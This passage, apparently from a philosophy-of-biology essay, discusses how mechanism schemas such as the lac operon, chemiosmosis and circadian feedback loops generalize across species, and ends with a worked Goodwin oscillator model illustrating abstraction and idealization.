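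Havstad accepts that the crabs and snails form a mechanism, and that Darden and Cain's schema is a fair account of selection as a type of process. The schema has some content, since it excludes Pauling's template theory, in which no variants exist before the antigen arrives. But a biologist who learns that a new case fits the schema still knows very little about its parts.

In *Three Kinds of New Mechanism*, Levy points out that how much the dispute matters depends on what someone claims about mechanisms. The view that good explanations always cite parts and their organization faces a counterexample if statistics about populations explain adaptation better. But a philosopher who only recommends taking systems apart as a research method can admit that it suits some systems better than others.

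### Gene regulation

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* makes large amounts of the enzyme that digests lactose only when lactose is present. Biologists at first called this "enzyme adaptation", as if the bacterium were acquiring a new ability to suit its surroundings. Darden and Cain cite it as a problem wrongly classed as adaptation. The bacterium already had the necessary genes and lactose caused it to use them, so neither a selective nor an instructive theory applied.

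In 1961, François Jacob and Jacques Monod published their model of how the control works. Three genes lie side by side on the bacterium's DNA. One codes for the enzyme that splits lactose, one for a carrier that brings lactose into the cell, and one for another enzyme. The cell copies all three into a single messenger RNA. A separate gene codes for a repressor, which binds to a short stretch of DNA called the operator, near the start of the three genes, and prevents the copying. When lactose enters the cell, the cell turns some of it into a related sugar that binds to the repressor and causes it to detach from the operator. Jacob and Monod called the operator and the genes it controls an operon.

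Their evidence came largely from mutants that made the enzyme all the time. In some, the repressor gene was faulty. A working copy of the gene elsewhere in the cell restored control, so the gene had to make something that could move around the cell. In other mutants the operator was faulty, and a working operator on another piece of DNA did not restore control of the genes beside the faulty one. The operator therefore had to be a site on the DNA that affects only its neighbours. In an experiment with Arthur Pardee, they let bacteria pass working copies of the enzyme and repressor genes to bacteria that had neither. The recipients began making the enzyme within minutes, without lactose, and stopped an hour or two later, once repressor had built up.

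Jacob had also studied viruses that lie dormant in bacterial DNA, and saw that a repressor would explain their dormancy too. Finding the same kind of control in two such different phenomena suggested a general principle, and Monod liked the idea that whatever held for *E. coli* would also hold for elephants. In 1961 Jacob and Monod proposed that similar controls could explain how an animal's cells become different from one another although they have the same genes.

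The operon itself mostly did not generalize to animals, plants and fungi, whose cells generally copy each gene into its own messenger RNA and usually make only one protein from each messenger. Yeast, for example, has three neighbouring genes for digesting the sugar galactose, but it copies each one separately, and a protein called Gal4 binds near all of them to switch them on. Roundworms are a partial exception. About 15 percent of the genes of *Caenorhabditis elegans* lie in clusters that the worm copies together, but it then cuts the RNA into separate messengers.

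Other parts of the model needed correction even in bacteria. Jacob and Monod had thought the repressor was probably RNA, but Walter Gilbert and Benno Müller-Hill isolated it in 1966 and showed it was a protein. Jacob and Monod had also expected control to work by repression. Ellis Englesberg found that the bacterium's genes for using another sugar, arabinose, need an activator, and the lactose genes turned out to need one too in order to work at full speed.

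A more abstract schema did extend to animals and plants. In this schema, a protein binds to a particular site on the DNA, often in response to a signal, and changes how fast the cell copies a gene into RNA. In the 1980s researchers tested this by moving parts between species. The yeast protein Gal4 switched on genes placed next to its binding site in fruit flies, tobacco plants and human cells. The bacterial lactose repressor could likewise block genes in mammalian cells that had been given its operator.

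Someone who knows only this schema can't tell whether a given protein will activate or repress a gene, or where its binding site is. In animals the site may be tens of thousands of bases from the gene, and the DNA is wound around proteins, so the cell often has to loosen it first. The schema also leaves out other ways cells control their proteins, such as small RNAs that block messenger RNAs.

### Chemiosmosis

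Cells make ATP, their main fuel, by attaching a phosphate group to a molecule called ADP. In mitochondria, electrons from food supply the energy as they pass along a chain of membrane proteins to oxygen. Chloroplasts, the parts of plant cells that capture light, use a similar chain powered by sunlight. In the 1950s, biochemists knew that electron flow and ATP production went together, but not what connected them.

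In 1953 Bill Slater proposed a chemical link, in which the electron chain produces a compound with a high-energy bond and an enzyme uses that energy to attach phosphate to ADP. His proposal sensibly extended the reaction schema that Zamecnik's group also started from. Biochemists already knew that cells make some ATP this way while breaking down sugar, and they had isolated the intermediate compound. According to a lecture on the website of the Bibliotheca Alexandrina, some of the world's best-known biochemists were convinced that someone would isolate Slater's compound too. They searched for years, but none of the candidates held up.

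Peter Mitchell proposed in 1961 that no such compound exists. As electrons move along the chain, protons (hydrogen ions) move across the membrane, which does not otherwise let them through. The protons then flow back through an enzyme, ATP synthase, and this flow supplies the energy for making ATP. The link between the two processes is a difference in acidity and electric charge across the membrane. Mitchell called the process chemiosmotic. At room temperature, the available energy per proton, in millivolts, is

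voltage across the membrane + 59 × difference in pH

If Mitchell was right, a pH difference that an experimenter created by hand should be enough to make ATP.

André Jagendorf did not set out to show this. Dilley, who studied chloroplasts at the time, recalls that in 1963 Jagendorf and Geoffrey Hind were working on the "high energy intermediate". Illuminated chloroplasts could still make ATP shortly after the light went off, so they had evidently stored energy in some form.

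In 1966 Jagendorf and Ernest Uribe soaked spinach chloroplasts in a bath at pH 4, so that the compartments inside them became acidic. They then raised the pH outside to 8 and added ADP and phosphate. Huskey's *Photophosphorylation is Chemisomotic* gives the soaking time as 60 seconds and says the chloroplasts had 15 seconds to make ATP. Macmillan's *A Proton Gradient across the Thylakoid Membrane Drives ATP Synthesis*, a textbook account, gives the soaking time as several hours. In both accounts the chloroplasts made ATP in the dark, when light could not drive any electrons. By the formula, a difference of four pH units equals about 236 millivolts, or 5.4 kilocalories per mole of protons. Making ATP in a cell takes around 12 kilocalories per mole, so three protons would supply enough energy for each molecule.

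This did not rule out a chemical intermediate. The chloroplasts still had all their machinery, so a defender of Slater's schema could say that the gradient had driven part of it backwards and produced the missing compound. Efraim Racker and Walther Stoeckenius met this objection in 1974 with artificial vesicles, tiny bubbles of membrane containing bacteriorhodopsin, a light-driven proton pump from a salt-loving microbe, and ATP synthase from cow hearts. The vesicles had no electron chain to produce an intermediate, and the two proteins came from very distantly related organisms. The vesicles made ATP in the light and none in the dark. Macmillan concludes that a membrane, a proton gradient and ATP synthase are sufficient. According to Macmillan's *Testing the chemiosmotic hypothesis*, the synthase faces the opposite way from its position in a mitochondrion, so the schema can omit even the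 direction in which protons cross the membrane.

In *Reconstitution of active transport in proteoliposomes containing cytochrome o oxidase*, Matsushita, Patel and colleagues (1983) found that a proton gradient can also move substances into vesicles with only two purified bacterial proteins in the membrane, a proton pump and the lactose carrier from Jacob and Monod's operon. In *Light-driven production of ATP catalysed by F0F1-ATP synthase* (1998), the pump was artificial. Some bacteria use sodium ions instead of protons. The schema that covers all these cases specifies only that an energy source moves ions across a sealed membrane and that the ions do work on their way back.

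Biochemists accepted the abstract schema before they had the details, and several of Mitchell's details, such as the number of protons needed per ATP, turned out to be wrong. In a later lecture, Mitchell said that biochemists could answer in general terms what the electron chain is and does, and had made considerable progress on how it works. A few biochemists still dispute the schema itself. *A protet-based model that can account for energy coupling* (2024) accepts that large artificial gradients can drive ATP synthesis, but questions whether this shows that the gradient links the electron chain to ATP synthesis under normal conditions.

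Slater's schema also remains correct for the process where biochemists first found it. When cells break down sugar, they make ATP through a chemical intermediate, and this doesn't require a membrane.

| | Selection | Gene regulation | Chemiosmosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | Organisms adapting over generations | Lactose genes and dormant viruses in *E. coli* | ATP production in mitochondria and chloroplasts |
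| Details dropped | Organisms, inheritance, and in the brain also reproduction | Gene clusters, the shared messenger, repression as the only control | The electron chain, the direction of flow, protons, ATP as the only product |
| Evidence for extending it | Single cells that make one type of antibody | Yeast and bacterial proteins that control genes in other species | The acid bath and vesicles built from unrelated parts |
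| Where it stops | Responses that an organism already has the genes for | Control after the gene has been copied | ATP made through chemical intermediates |

### The limits of historical cases

These histories were easy to choose because the schemas succeeded. Philosophers of mechanism rely heavily on detailed case studies, and Levy notes that most of these come from cell and molecular biology and the study of nerves. Philosophers seldom discuss contrasting cases, such as the statistical behaviour of populations, where taking a system apart may help less. Darden calls the lessons of histories like these "compiled hindsight" and offers them as advice to scientists, without claiming that they will always be useful. The cases support that modest claim, but they don't show how often attempts to extend a schema succeed.

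Slater's chemical intermediate shows most clearly that a well-supported schema can fail to generalize. In 1960 it had a well-understood example and the support of leading biochemists, and it resembled many other reactions in the cell. Mitchell's schema had none of these advantages. Slater's was no more detailed or concrete than Mitchell's, so nobody could have told from the two descriptions which would hold in mitochondria. Pauling's template also had a good precedent, at least in retrospect, because a strand of DNA serves as a template for a new strand.

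Hindsight also affects how historians describe successful schemas. Only part of Jacob and Monod's model spread widely. A prediction in 1961 that animals control their genes with operons would have been wrong. Biologists dropped the operon and the emphasis on repression from the schema as they found cases that lacked them, so the schema is bound to fit those cases. Fitting a case that nobody had yet examined would be better evidence that the schema generalizes.

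A fairer test would start from a list of the extensions biologists were proposing at some date, before anyone knew the results. For 1961, the list could include clonal selection, proton gradients, the chemical intermediate in mitochondria, and the operon as a design for gene control in all organisms. The last two failed, and even this list includes only proposals famous enough to be remembered.

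## What comparative biology says about when mechanisms recur

In 1961, nobody could have predicted from descriptions of the mechanisms alone that proton gradients would be found in nearly all forms of life and operons mostly in bacteria. To predict where a mechanism will recur, biologists look at how species are related and what pressures they faced. Two species may share a mechanism because they inherited it from a common ancestor (homology) or because their ancestors evolved it separately under similar pressures (convergence). Either can be a reason to expect the mechanism in an unstudied species, but they support different expectations.

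Homology supports detailed predictions. All mammals have hair. It is conceivable that hair evolved separately in every species, as Sober (1997) remarks in *Two Outbreaks of Lawlessness in Recent Philosophy of Biology*, but a single origin in a common ancestor is a much simpler explanation, so biologists prefer it unless the evidence goes against it. A zoologist who discovers a new mammal can therefore expect its hair to be made of the same protein as other mammals' hair. This expectation weakens for more distant relatives and does not extend beyond the descendants of that ancestor. But if thousands of species inherited a mechanism from one ancestor, it evolved only once, and the number of species is no reason to think it would evolve again.

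Convergent evolution supports vaguer predictions than shared ancestry does, but across a wider range of organisms. Birds and bats evolved wings separately, so a biologist can expect another flying animal to have a large, light surface that pushes against the air, but has no reason to expect feathers. If a problem has many workable solutions, two species that face it are less likely to share a mechanism. But each independent origin of a solution is separate evidence that the problem favours it.

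### The clock in flies and mice

Many organisms, from bacteria to humans, have an internal clock with a cycle of about 24 hours. Daylight resets the clock, but it keeps running in constant darkness. Fruit flies, for example, emerge from the pupa around dawn, and they do so at that hour even in total darkness. Temperature hardly affects the clock's speed, although most biochemical reactions go about twice as fast when it is 10 °C warmer.

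*Generalization and Discovery by Assuming Conserved Mechanisms* (Bechtel, 2009) describes how biologists extended an account of the circadian clock from flies to mammals. In 1971 Ronald Konopka and Seymour Benzer produced mutant flies whose cycles were too short, too long or absent, and traced all three mutations to one gene, *period* (*per*). In 1990 Paul Hardin, Jeffrey Hall and Michael Rosbash found that the amount of *per* messenger RNA rises and falls daily, and that the amount of the protein, PER, follows about eight hours behind. They proposed a feedback loop in which PER builds up, enters the cell nucleus and stops the cell from copying *per* into RNA. The existing PER then breaks down and copying resumes.

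This was a sketch with two gaps. Nobody knew what delayed PER's entry into the nucleus, or how PER could stop the copying, since it has no part that binds to DNA. A second gene, *timeless* (*tim*), filled the first gap in the mid-1990s. PER and TIM each have a stretch that keeps them out of the nucleus, but when they bind together they apparently cover these stretches and can enter. TIM cannot bind to DNA either, so biologists suspected that PER disables some other protein that switches *per* on.

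Biologists found that protein in mice. In 1994 Martha Vitaterna and colleagues found a mutant mouse with an unusually long cycle and named the gene *Clock*. Its protein, CLOCK, pairs with another protein, BMAL1, and in 1998 Nicholas Gekakis and colleagues showed that the mouse pair binds to the DNA next to the fly's *per* gene. Biologists soon found a fly version of CLOCK and evidence for one of BMAL1. Meanwhile, others had found *per* in mammals, where its protein is about 44 percent identical to the fly's. Mammals have three versions of the gene. A mouse that lacks any one of them still has a rhythm, but a mouse that lacks both *Per1* and *Per2* does not.

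Up to this point the fly mechanism seemed to carry over almost unchanged. Mammals also have a version of *tim*, and its protein binds to mammalian PER. But its level does not rise and fall daily in constant conditions, and light increases it, whereas light reduces TIM in flies.

In flies, light resets the clock through a protein called CRY, which resembles the blue-light sensors of plants and affects the amount of TIM. Mammals have two versions of CRY, and biologists at first assumed that these also detect light for the clock. Early experiments seemed to support this, since mice without CRY2 failed to adjust to light. But the same mice also had longer cycles in total darkness, which is odd if CRY2 is only a light sensor, and the experimenters tried to explain this away. In 1999, Gijsbertus van der Horst and colleagues found that mice lacking both versions lose their rhythm in constant darkness,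 and another group found that human CRY blocks the activity of CLOCK and BMAL1. In mammals, CRY is PER's partner, the role TIM has in flies.

So something else had to reset the mammalian clock. In 1998 biologists had discovered a light-sensitive protein, melanopsin, in the pigment cells of a frog, and two years later they found it in the mammalian retina. It occurs in the nerve cells that connect the retina to the brain's clock. Mice without melanopsin adjust their clocks to light less well, and mice that also lack rods and cones do not adjust them at all.

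TIM's role in mammals remained unclear. Mice without the gene die as embryos, so researchers couldn't remove it and observe the rhythm. In 2003 Jessica Barnes and colleagues suppressed the protein in slices of brain tissue, which stopped the rhythm, and proposed that TIM is still part of the clock as a partner of PER2. Bechtel considered the question open in 2009.

Bechtel concludes that biologists used conservation as a working assumption, and that it was most useful to them when it failed. When they saw that CRY had a new function, they knew to ask what had taken over its old one and what had become of TIM. But the assumption also encouraged researchers to discount the odd result with CRY2. They corrected the mistake within about a year because they could breed mutant mice and test them. A similar mistake could last much longer where direct tests are impossible, as they often are in humans.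 The clock is also a single success story, so we cannot infer from it how often the assumption misleads researchers.

In this case, homology was a good guide to which proteins exist in mammals but a poorer one to what each of them does. A biologist who had filled in the fly schema for mammals by matching protein names would have given TIM and CRY the wrong roles. The more abstract schema, in which a pair of proteins switches on the genes for its own inhibitors, did carry over from flies to mammals.

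### Clocks built from other parts

Flies and mammals share so many clock proteins that Rosbash (2009), in *The Implications of Multiple Circadian Clock Origins*, infers that their common ancestor, which lived more than 500 million years ago, already had a similar clock. The resemblance doesn't extend much beyond animals. *Spectres of Clock Evolution* reports that jellyfish and their relatives have a counterpart of BMAL1 but that nobody has found one in sponges, which suggests that the animal clock evolved around the time these lineages separated. According to *Perfecting the Life Clock*, the bread mould *Neurospora* has a loop made of the FRQ protein and a group of proteins called WHITE COLLAR, and the loop in plants includes two other proteins, TOC1 and CCA1.

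Cyanobacteria have a clock made of three proteins, KaiA, KaiB and KaiC. Biologists at first took it for another loop in which proteins control the copying of their own genes. Qin, Byrne and colleagues (2010), in *Coupling of a Core Post-Translational Pacemaker to a Slave Transcription/Translation Feedback Loop*, list the evidence for this. The amounts of the clock RNAs and proteins rise and fall daily, the proteins affect the copying of their own genes, and making the cell produce more of a clock protein can shift the clock. Biologists rely on the same kinds of evidence for the loops in animals, fungi and plants.

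This reading was wrong about what keeps time. KaiC gains and loses phosphate groups in a daily cycle, which continues in cells that have stopped making new RNA or protein. In *Reconstitution of circadian oscillation of cyanobacterial KaiC phosphorylation in vitro*, Nakajima and colleagues (2005) mixed the three proteins with ATP in a test tube, with no genes present, and the phosphate cycle continued. Its period hardly changed with temperature, and mutant forms of KaiC had the same periods in the tube as in living cells. A later summary of this work, *A Cyanobacterial Circadian Clock Based on the Kai Oscillator*, reports at least three full cycles.

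The test-tube clock still depends on feedback. KaiA makes KaiC add phosphate groups to itself. KaiC passes through four forms in a fixed order, and one of them, together with KaiB, inactivates KaiA. KaiC then loses its phosphate groups, which frees KaiA, and the cycle begins again. Living cyanobacteria also have a loop that involves copying genes, but Qin and colleagues treat it as secondary to the protein cycle.

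| | Activator | What blocks the activator | Role of gene copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | CLOCK with the fly's BMAL1 | PER with TIM | Part of the loop |
| Mouse | CLOCK with BMAL1 | PER with CRY | Part of the loop |
| *Neurospora* | WHITE COLLAR proteins | FRQ | Part of the loop |
| Cyanobacterium | KaiA | One form of KaiC, with KaiB | The rhythm continues without it |

*Exposure to Artificial Light at Night*, a review of how lighting affects wildlife, describes the clock in every organism as one or more loops of gene copying and protein production. The test-tube experiment shows that this isn't true of all clocks. It also slightly weakens the evidence that the other loops keep time, because the three findings that Qin and colleagues list would look much the same if a loop were following something else that keeps time. *Time to Eat Your Vegetables*, a review of clocks in plant-eating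 insects, notes that every well-studied clock includes a cycle of adding and removing phosphate groups. In most organisms with a cell nucleus, this cycle is coupled to the copying of genes.

Circadian clocks all share negative feedback between an activator and a repressor. Tyler, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution of the repression mechanisms in circadian clocks*, found that one mathematical model describes how rhythms arise in both cyanobacteria and organisms with a cell nucleus, although the role of transcription differs. The schema that fits every clock therefore includes no particular protein and no genes. It is also close to what one would expect without studying any organism, because a chemical system can hardly sustain a regular rhythm unless its products eventually inhibit their own production. A biologist who knows only this schema knows where to start investigating a newly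 discovered clock, but very little about what the clock is made of.

Having versions of the same proteins also does not guarantee a working circadian clock. *Reconstruction of the ancient cyanobacterial proto-circadian clock system KaiABC* describes an attempt to recreate the ancestral versions of the three Kai proteins. The modern proteins cycled in the test tube with a period of about 22 hours, but the ancestral ones, alone or mixed with modern ones, produced no detectable rhythm.

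### Inherited traits with changed mechanisms

The replacement of TIM by CRY is one of many known cases in which two species keep a trait inherited from a common ancestor while the mechanism that produces it changes in one or both lines. When the trait is a body part and the mechanism is the one that builds it, biologists call this developmental system drift. For example, the roundworms *Caenorhabditis elegans* and *Pristionchus pacificus* grow a vulva from corresponding cells. In *C. elegans*, a single neighbouring cell starts the process with a growth factor, whereas in *P. pacificus* several cells of the gonad take part and the signal is mainly a protein from another family, Wnt.

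Mechanisms can drift because natural selection acts on the traits they produce. If two signals contribute to building an organ, a mutation that weakens one of them may do no harm, and over many generations the other can take over completely. Shared descent is therefore a good reason to expect the same trait in a related species, but a weaker reason to expect the same mechanism behind it.

Biologists are also unsure how many times biological clocks evolved. *Exposure to Artificial Light at Night* reports the common view that they arose several times, since they work alike but have different molecules. If that were certain, the recurrence of feedback would be due to convergence and good evidence that timekeeping requires it. But a single ancient clock whose proteins were replaced one after another would leave the same pattern today. Some biologists have proposed that all clocks share an older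 mechanism based on proteins called peroxiredoxins, though *Spectres of Clock Evolution* says that few accept this. Separate origins still seem more likely for cyanobacteria and animals, because their clocks differ in the role of the genes as well as in their proteins.

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) studied how much a mechanism can change before its output changes. They simulated the pyloric rhythm, a pattern of nerve activity that drives muscles in the lobster stomach. Three groups of neurons fire in a fixed order. The pacemaker group fires a burst and inhibits the other two, LP and PY. When the inhibition ends, the LP neuron rebounds and fires, followed by the PY neurons. Biologists know the wiring of this circuit well, and all its connections are inhibitory except the electrical ones within the pacemaker group.

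Prinz and colleagues represented each group by one model neuron. They used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, which differed in how easily various ions could cross the membrane. Seven connections joined the neurons. The three connections onto PY could have six strengths and the other four could have five, from zero up to a strength at which the connection practically fixes the voltage of the receiving cell. They simulated every combination:

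5 × 5 × 6 neurons × 5⁴ × 6³ connection strengths = 20,250,000 networks

Of these, 4,047,375 (20 percent) fired in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then applied a stricter test, based on recordings from 99 lobsters. All 15 measured features, such as the length of the cycle and of each burst, had to lie within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average. This left 452,516, or 2.2 percent of all networks.

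The successful networks differed widely. All 150 combinations of neurons could produce a proper rhythm. Six of the seven connections took every strength from zero to the maximum, so some networks lacked a connection that exists in the animal. The seventh, from LP to PY, was stronger than the second-lowest non-zero setting in only 0.1 percent of the successful networks, and it is weak in real lobsters too. Even among networks whose 15 measurements all lay within 10 percent of a chosen network's, most connections varied over the whole range.

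The values still matter. Almost 98 percent of the combinations failed the strict test, so a connection can have almost any strength only if the rest of the network compensates for it. Averaging many working networks may therefore produce one that doesn't work. The result also comes from models, and Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues, in *Models wagging the dog*, question whether a database of simulations can show how real nervous systems are built. Prinz and colleagues do cite measurements in which the same identified neuron differs severalfold between animals. Similarly, in a newer model described in *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, circuits that all fired in the same order had 7 of 15 parameters spread over more than 94 percent of the allowed range.

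Circuits with the same output can also respond differently to a disturbance. Prinz and colleagues tested their networks in only one condition, and acknowledge that fewer would pass if they also had to work under the various chemicals that modulate the rhythm in a living lobster. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* makes the related point that disturbances can reveal hidden differences between circuits that seem identical. A schema that gives the wiring and the order of firing may explain the rhythm in all lobsters, but predicting how one lobster will respond to a drug requires that animal's parameter values.

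### Checking a few stages

Related species can differ in their mechanisms, so a researcher has to check the species of interest. But checking seems to require the very knowledge that the animal model was supposed to supply, a problem Daniel Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. One way out is to assume that a result carries over unless there is a reason to think otherwise. *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott's review of Steel's book *Across the Boundaries* (2008), points out that this makes extrapolation easiest to justify when people know least, because they then have no reason to think otherwise.

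Steel's alternative is comparative process tracing. Researchers first work out the mechanism in the animal. They then identify the stages where the two species are likely to differ in ways that matter, and compare only those. If any difference at earlier stages would show up at a later one, comparing the later stage is enough.

Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a poison from moulds that grow on food. It causes liver cancer in rats, but experiments on mice had found no such effect. People with more exposure to it get more cancer, but that is only a correlation, and testing it on people would be unethical. Researchers therefore needed to know whether humans are more like rats or more like mice. The body processes aflatoxin in two phases, the first of which is similar in all three species, though faster in mice. In the second, mice detoxify the poison very effectively, but rats and humans do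 not. What remains binds to DNA at the base guanine and causes a characteristic mutation, which researchers found in living rats and in human cells in a dish. They concluded that the rat was the better model.

The method depends on knowing beforehand where species tend to differ. Toxicologists knew from other poisons that species tend to differ in metabolism, but in a new field nobody may know where the differences are. Even for aflatoxin the contrast between species was less clear than it looked, since some studies report that it does cause cancer in infant mice.

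Russo (2009), in *Comparative process tracing*, explains the theorem behind Steel's method. Suppose that a substance promotes cancer in rats, and that none of the routes by which it acts has the opposite effect. Then it promotes cancer in humans if and only if the mechanism is intact in at least some humans. This conclusion concerns only the direction of the effect and leaves open how large it is and how many people it applies to. Russo objects that it also does not show that humans have the same mechanism, since different mechanisms can produce the same pattern of causes and effects. She adds that doctors extend the results of clinical trials to other patients without comparing mechanisms.

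Steel has conceded that comparative process tracing is a form of reasoning by analogy. This makes it similar to Bechtel and Abrahamsen's account, in which researchers compare new cases with a typical one, but Steel adds advice about where to look. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* compares the method with three others, including reasoning from evolutionary relationships, and argues that a strategy is more reliable the more directly it establishes that the mechanisms are similar. The history of CRY supports this ranking, since shared descent suggested the wrong function and experiments on mice corrected it.

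### Are biological generalizations accidents?

Beatty (1995), in *The Evolutionary Contingency Thesis*, argues that even if biologists found a mechanism in every species they examined, they would not have found a law of biology. On this view, some generalizations about living things are really mathematics, physics or chemistry, and the rest are distinctively biological and describe outcomes of evolution that could have been otherwise.

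Beatty illustrates the difference with two statements that may both be true. No solid sphere of enriched uranium is 100 metres across, and no solid sphere of gold is either. The uranium sphere is impossible because it would far exceed the critical mass, but the gold sphere is just something nobody has made. Beatty thinks biological generalizations are like the statement about gold, for two reasons. Conditions change, so selection may later remove what it once made common. And even under the same pressures, evolution can lead from the same starting point to different results, because mutations arise by chance and a problem can have several solutions. Darwin thought that orchids had descended from one species and all needed insects to cross-fertilize them, yet different orchids use different parts of the flower to attract or trap the insects.

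One of Beatty's main examples is the Krebs cycle, a series of eight reactions by which organisms that use oxygen break down food. Chemistry explains each reaction, but evolution explains why nearly all such organisms have it, and some species use a shortcut that skips two of the steps. Beatty infers that biologists should expect to need several mechanisms for almost any range of phenomena, and should argue about the scope of each one, meaning the share of cases it covers.

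Sober replies that there must be a law in the background. If certain past conditions caused a generalization to hold, then the statement "whenever those conditions occur, the generalization will hold afterwards" need not be an accident. He also denies that only biologists argue about how much each cause contributes. Physicists ask how much of a feather's fall is due to gravity and how much to air resistance, and nobody concludes from this that physics has no laws.

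In *Pragmatic Laws* (1997), the philosopher Sandra Mitchell accepts Sober's logic but thinks it hides what matters. The conditions that produced a biological regularity are numerous and unstable, and a small change in them could have led to a very different result. Physical laws depend on conditions too. Fourier's law of heat conduction presupposes that the universe has not reached a uniform temperature, but this has been true since the beginning and is unlikely to change soon. Mitchell therefore suggests asking how stable the conditions behind a generalization are, instead of whether it counts as a law. That question is more useful to someone who wants to extend a mechanism. For example, the genetic code may have begun as an accident, but Crick argued that any later change would have altered a great many proteins at once. That would explain why the code has varied so little, whereas the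 clock's light sensor has changed between flies and mice.

Waters (1998), in *Causal Regularities in the Biological World of Contingent Distributions*, separates two claims that biologists often combine in one sentence. "The major arteries have a thick elastic layer that lets them expand" is partly a claim about where a kind of tissue occurs, which is an accident of evolution, and partly a claim about what that tissue does under pressure, which holds wherever it occurs. In a schema, the first kind of claim is about scope and the second is about how the mechanism works. Beatty's argument is strong against claims about scope but weaker against claims about how a mechanism works, such as "PER and CRY together block CLOCK and BMAL1", although Beatty could reply that this is only chemistry.

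*Laws of biological design* (2010) offers a counterexample to Beatty from virology. The protein shells of spherical viruses consist of 60 × T subunits, where T = h² + hk + k² and h and k are whole numbers. T can therefore be 1, 3, 4 or 7, but not 2, 5 or 6. The paper argues that this is a distinctively biological law even if spherical viruses exist by accident. But the rule comes largely from geometry, which Beatty had already set apart from biology, and it has exceptions. The shell of a polyomavirus has 360 subunits, which would make T equal to 6.

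## The philosophical dispute over leaving out detail

The schema that fits every circadian clock includes no genes and no particular protein, because biologists left those details out to widen its scope. Some philosophers think a description with fewer details is a weaker explanation that scientists accept for convenience. Others think leaving out the right details can make an explanation better.

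### Omission and distortion

Godfrey-Smith (2006), in *Abstractions, Idealizations, and Evolutionary Biology*, distinguishes abstraction from idealization, which people often confuse. Abstraction means ignoring some of a system's features while still making only true statements about it. Idealization means simplifying by describing the system as having features it clearly doesn't have. Every description is abstract to some degree, because nobody can mention everything, but idealization is optional, and a scientist could try to avoid it entirely.

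Abstraction and idealization are easy to confuse because "leaving out friction" can mean either. A physicist can describe a sliding block in words without mentioning friction. But an equation for the block's motion with no friction term describes a block on a frictionless surface, even if the physicist meant only to omit friction. Biologists who use the simplest models of evolution do both. They track how common each version of one gene is and ignore most other facts about the organisms, which is abstraction. They also treat the population as infinite and free of mutation, which is idealization.

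Arnon Levy accepts the core of this distinction but changes two parts of it. Levy treats abstraction as comparative, so one description is more abstract than another of the same thing if it contains less information, and either may be false. Levy also requires idealization to be deliberate. Watson's picture of RNA with holes for amino acids was false, but Watson believed it, so it was an error rather than an idealization. As with schemas and sketches, a reader can't always tell an error from an idealization, because that depends on what the writer knew.

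Leaving out details or imagining them away can mislead people. If the simplified description is useful, they may conclude that the missing details do not exist. Godfrey-Smith emphasizes a subtler mistake, treating the product of an abstraction as an extra thing in the world. For instance, critics of heritability statistics complain that researchers treat a number that summarizes a population as a separate cause. A biologist would make the same mistake by thinking of negative feedback as one more component of a biological clock, alongside its proteins.

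### A feedback loop that may or may not oscillate

A small model makes it possible to test what each philosophical position implies. The biologist Brian Goodwin proposed models of this kind in the 1960s. A gene produces messenger RNA (x), the RNA produces a protein (y), and the protein gives rise to an inhibitor (z) that slows the production of the RNA:

- messenger RNA: dx/dt = 1/(1 + zⁿ) − kx
- protein: dy/dt = x − ky
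- inhibitor: dz/dt = y − kz

Here dx/dt is the rate at which x changes. Each substance breaks down at a rate proportional to its amount, and k sets how fast. The RNA is produced at rate 1 when there is no inhibitor, and this rate falls towards 0 as z grows. The number n sets how abruptly this rate falls.

The loop has one steady state, where production and breakdown balance for all three substances. Setting the three rates to zero gives z(1 + zⁿ) = 1/k³. With k = 0.5 and n = 10, z is about 1.19. Whether the amounts settle there depends on how strongly production responds to small changes in z. If z rises by 1 percent from its steady value, production falls by about S percent, where

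S = n·zⁿ/(1 + zⁿ)

The loop oscillates only if S exceeds 8. For the rhythm to continue, a peak in z must lead to a trough in z half a cycle later. The inhibition is immediate, so the three steps must supply this delay, a sixth of a cycle each. A step that delays a swing by that much also halves its percentage size, so only an eighth of the swing is left after three steps. Each swing is therefore smaller than the last unless the percentage change in production is more than eight times the percentage change in z.

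With k = 0.5 and n = 10, S is about 8.5, so the loop oscillates. With n = 4, it cannot oscillate for any value of k, because zⁿ/(1 + zⁿ) is always less than 1, which keeps S below 4. Slightly faster breakdown stops the oscillation even with n = 10, and a loop with only two steps cannot oscillate at all, because two steps cannot delay the signal by half a cycle.

| Steps | n | k | S | S needed | Result |
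|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 0.5 | 8.5 | more than 8 | Lasting rhythm |
| 3 | 10 | 0.6 | 7.6 | more than 8 | Rhythm dies out |
| 3 | 4 | 0.5 | 3.3 | more than 8 | Rhythm dies out |
| 2 | 10 | 0.5 | 7.2 | no value is enough | Rhythm dies out |

A schema containing only "the product inhibits its own production" fits all four loops, so it omits what determines whether a loop produces a rhythm. The PER feedback loop that Hardin, Hall and Rosbash proposed for flies had the same gap. Bechtel points out in *Explaining Features of Fine-Grained Phenomena Using Abstract Analyses of Phenomena and Mechanisms* that a verbal account of the loop leaves open whether the oscillation continues or fades. To find out, researchers turned to a computational model that Albert Goldbeter published in 1995.

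Goodwin's loop, as written here, is also idealized, since no cell breaks down three substances at exactly the same rate. Here we can calculate the effect of the distortion. If the three breakdown rates are a, b and c, S has to exceed (a + b)(b + c)(c + a)/abc for a rhythm to occur. This threshold is 8 when the rates are equal and higher otherwise. With rates of 1, 1 and 2, for example, it is 9. Equal rates are therefore the most favourable case for a rhythm, so the conclusion that n = 4 is too small also holds for unequal rates.

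### Completeness as an ideal

Machamer, Darden and Craver described sketches as descriptions with gaps to fill, which suggests that a fuller explanation is a better one. Craver later placed descriptions of mechanisms on a scale from sketches to ideally complete descriptions. David Kaplan wrote in 2011 that a more accurate and detailed model explains better, other things being equal. Critics took such remarks to mean that more detail is always better, which would make every schema an inferior explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver denies holding this view. He points out that an ideally complete explanation would often be unwieldy, and that scientists have legitimate practical reasons to omit details. This answer still leaves the complete description as the standard.

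For Goodwin's loop, the ideal is sensible up to a point. Someone who knows only that the product inhibits its own production should find out n, k and the number of steps. Following the ideal would also mean adding the inhibitor's full amino acid sequence. The sequence would help explain why n is 10, but once n is known, it doesn't help explain why the loop oscillates.

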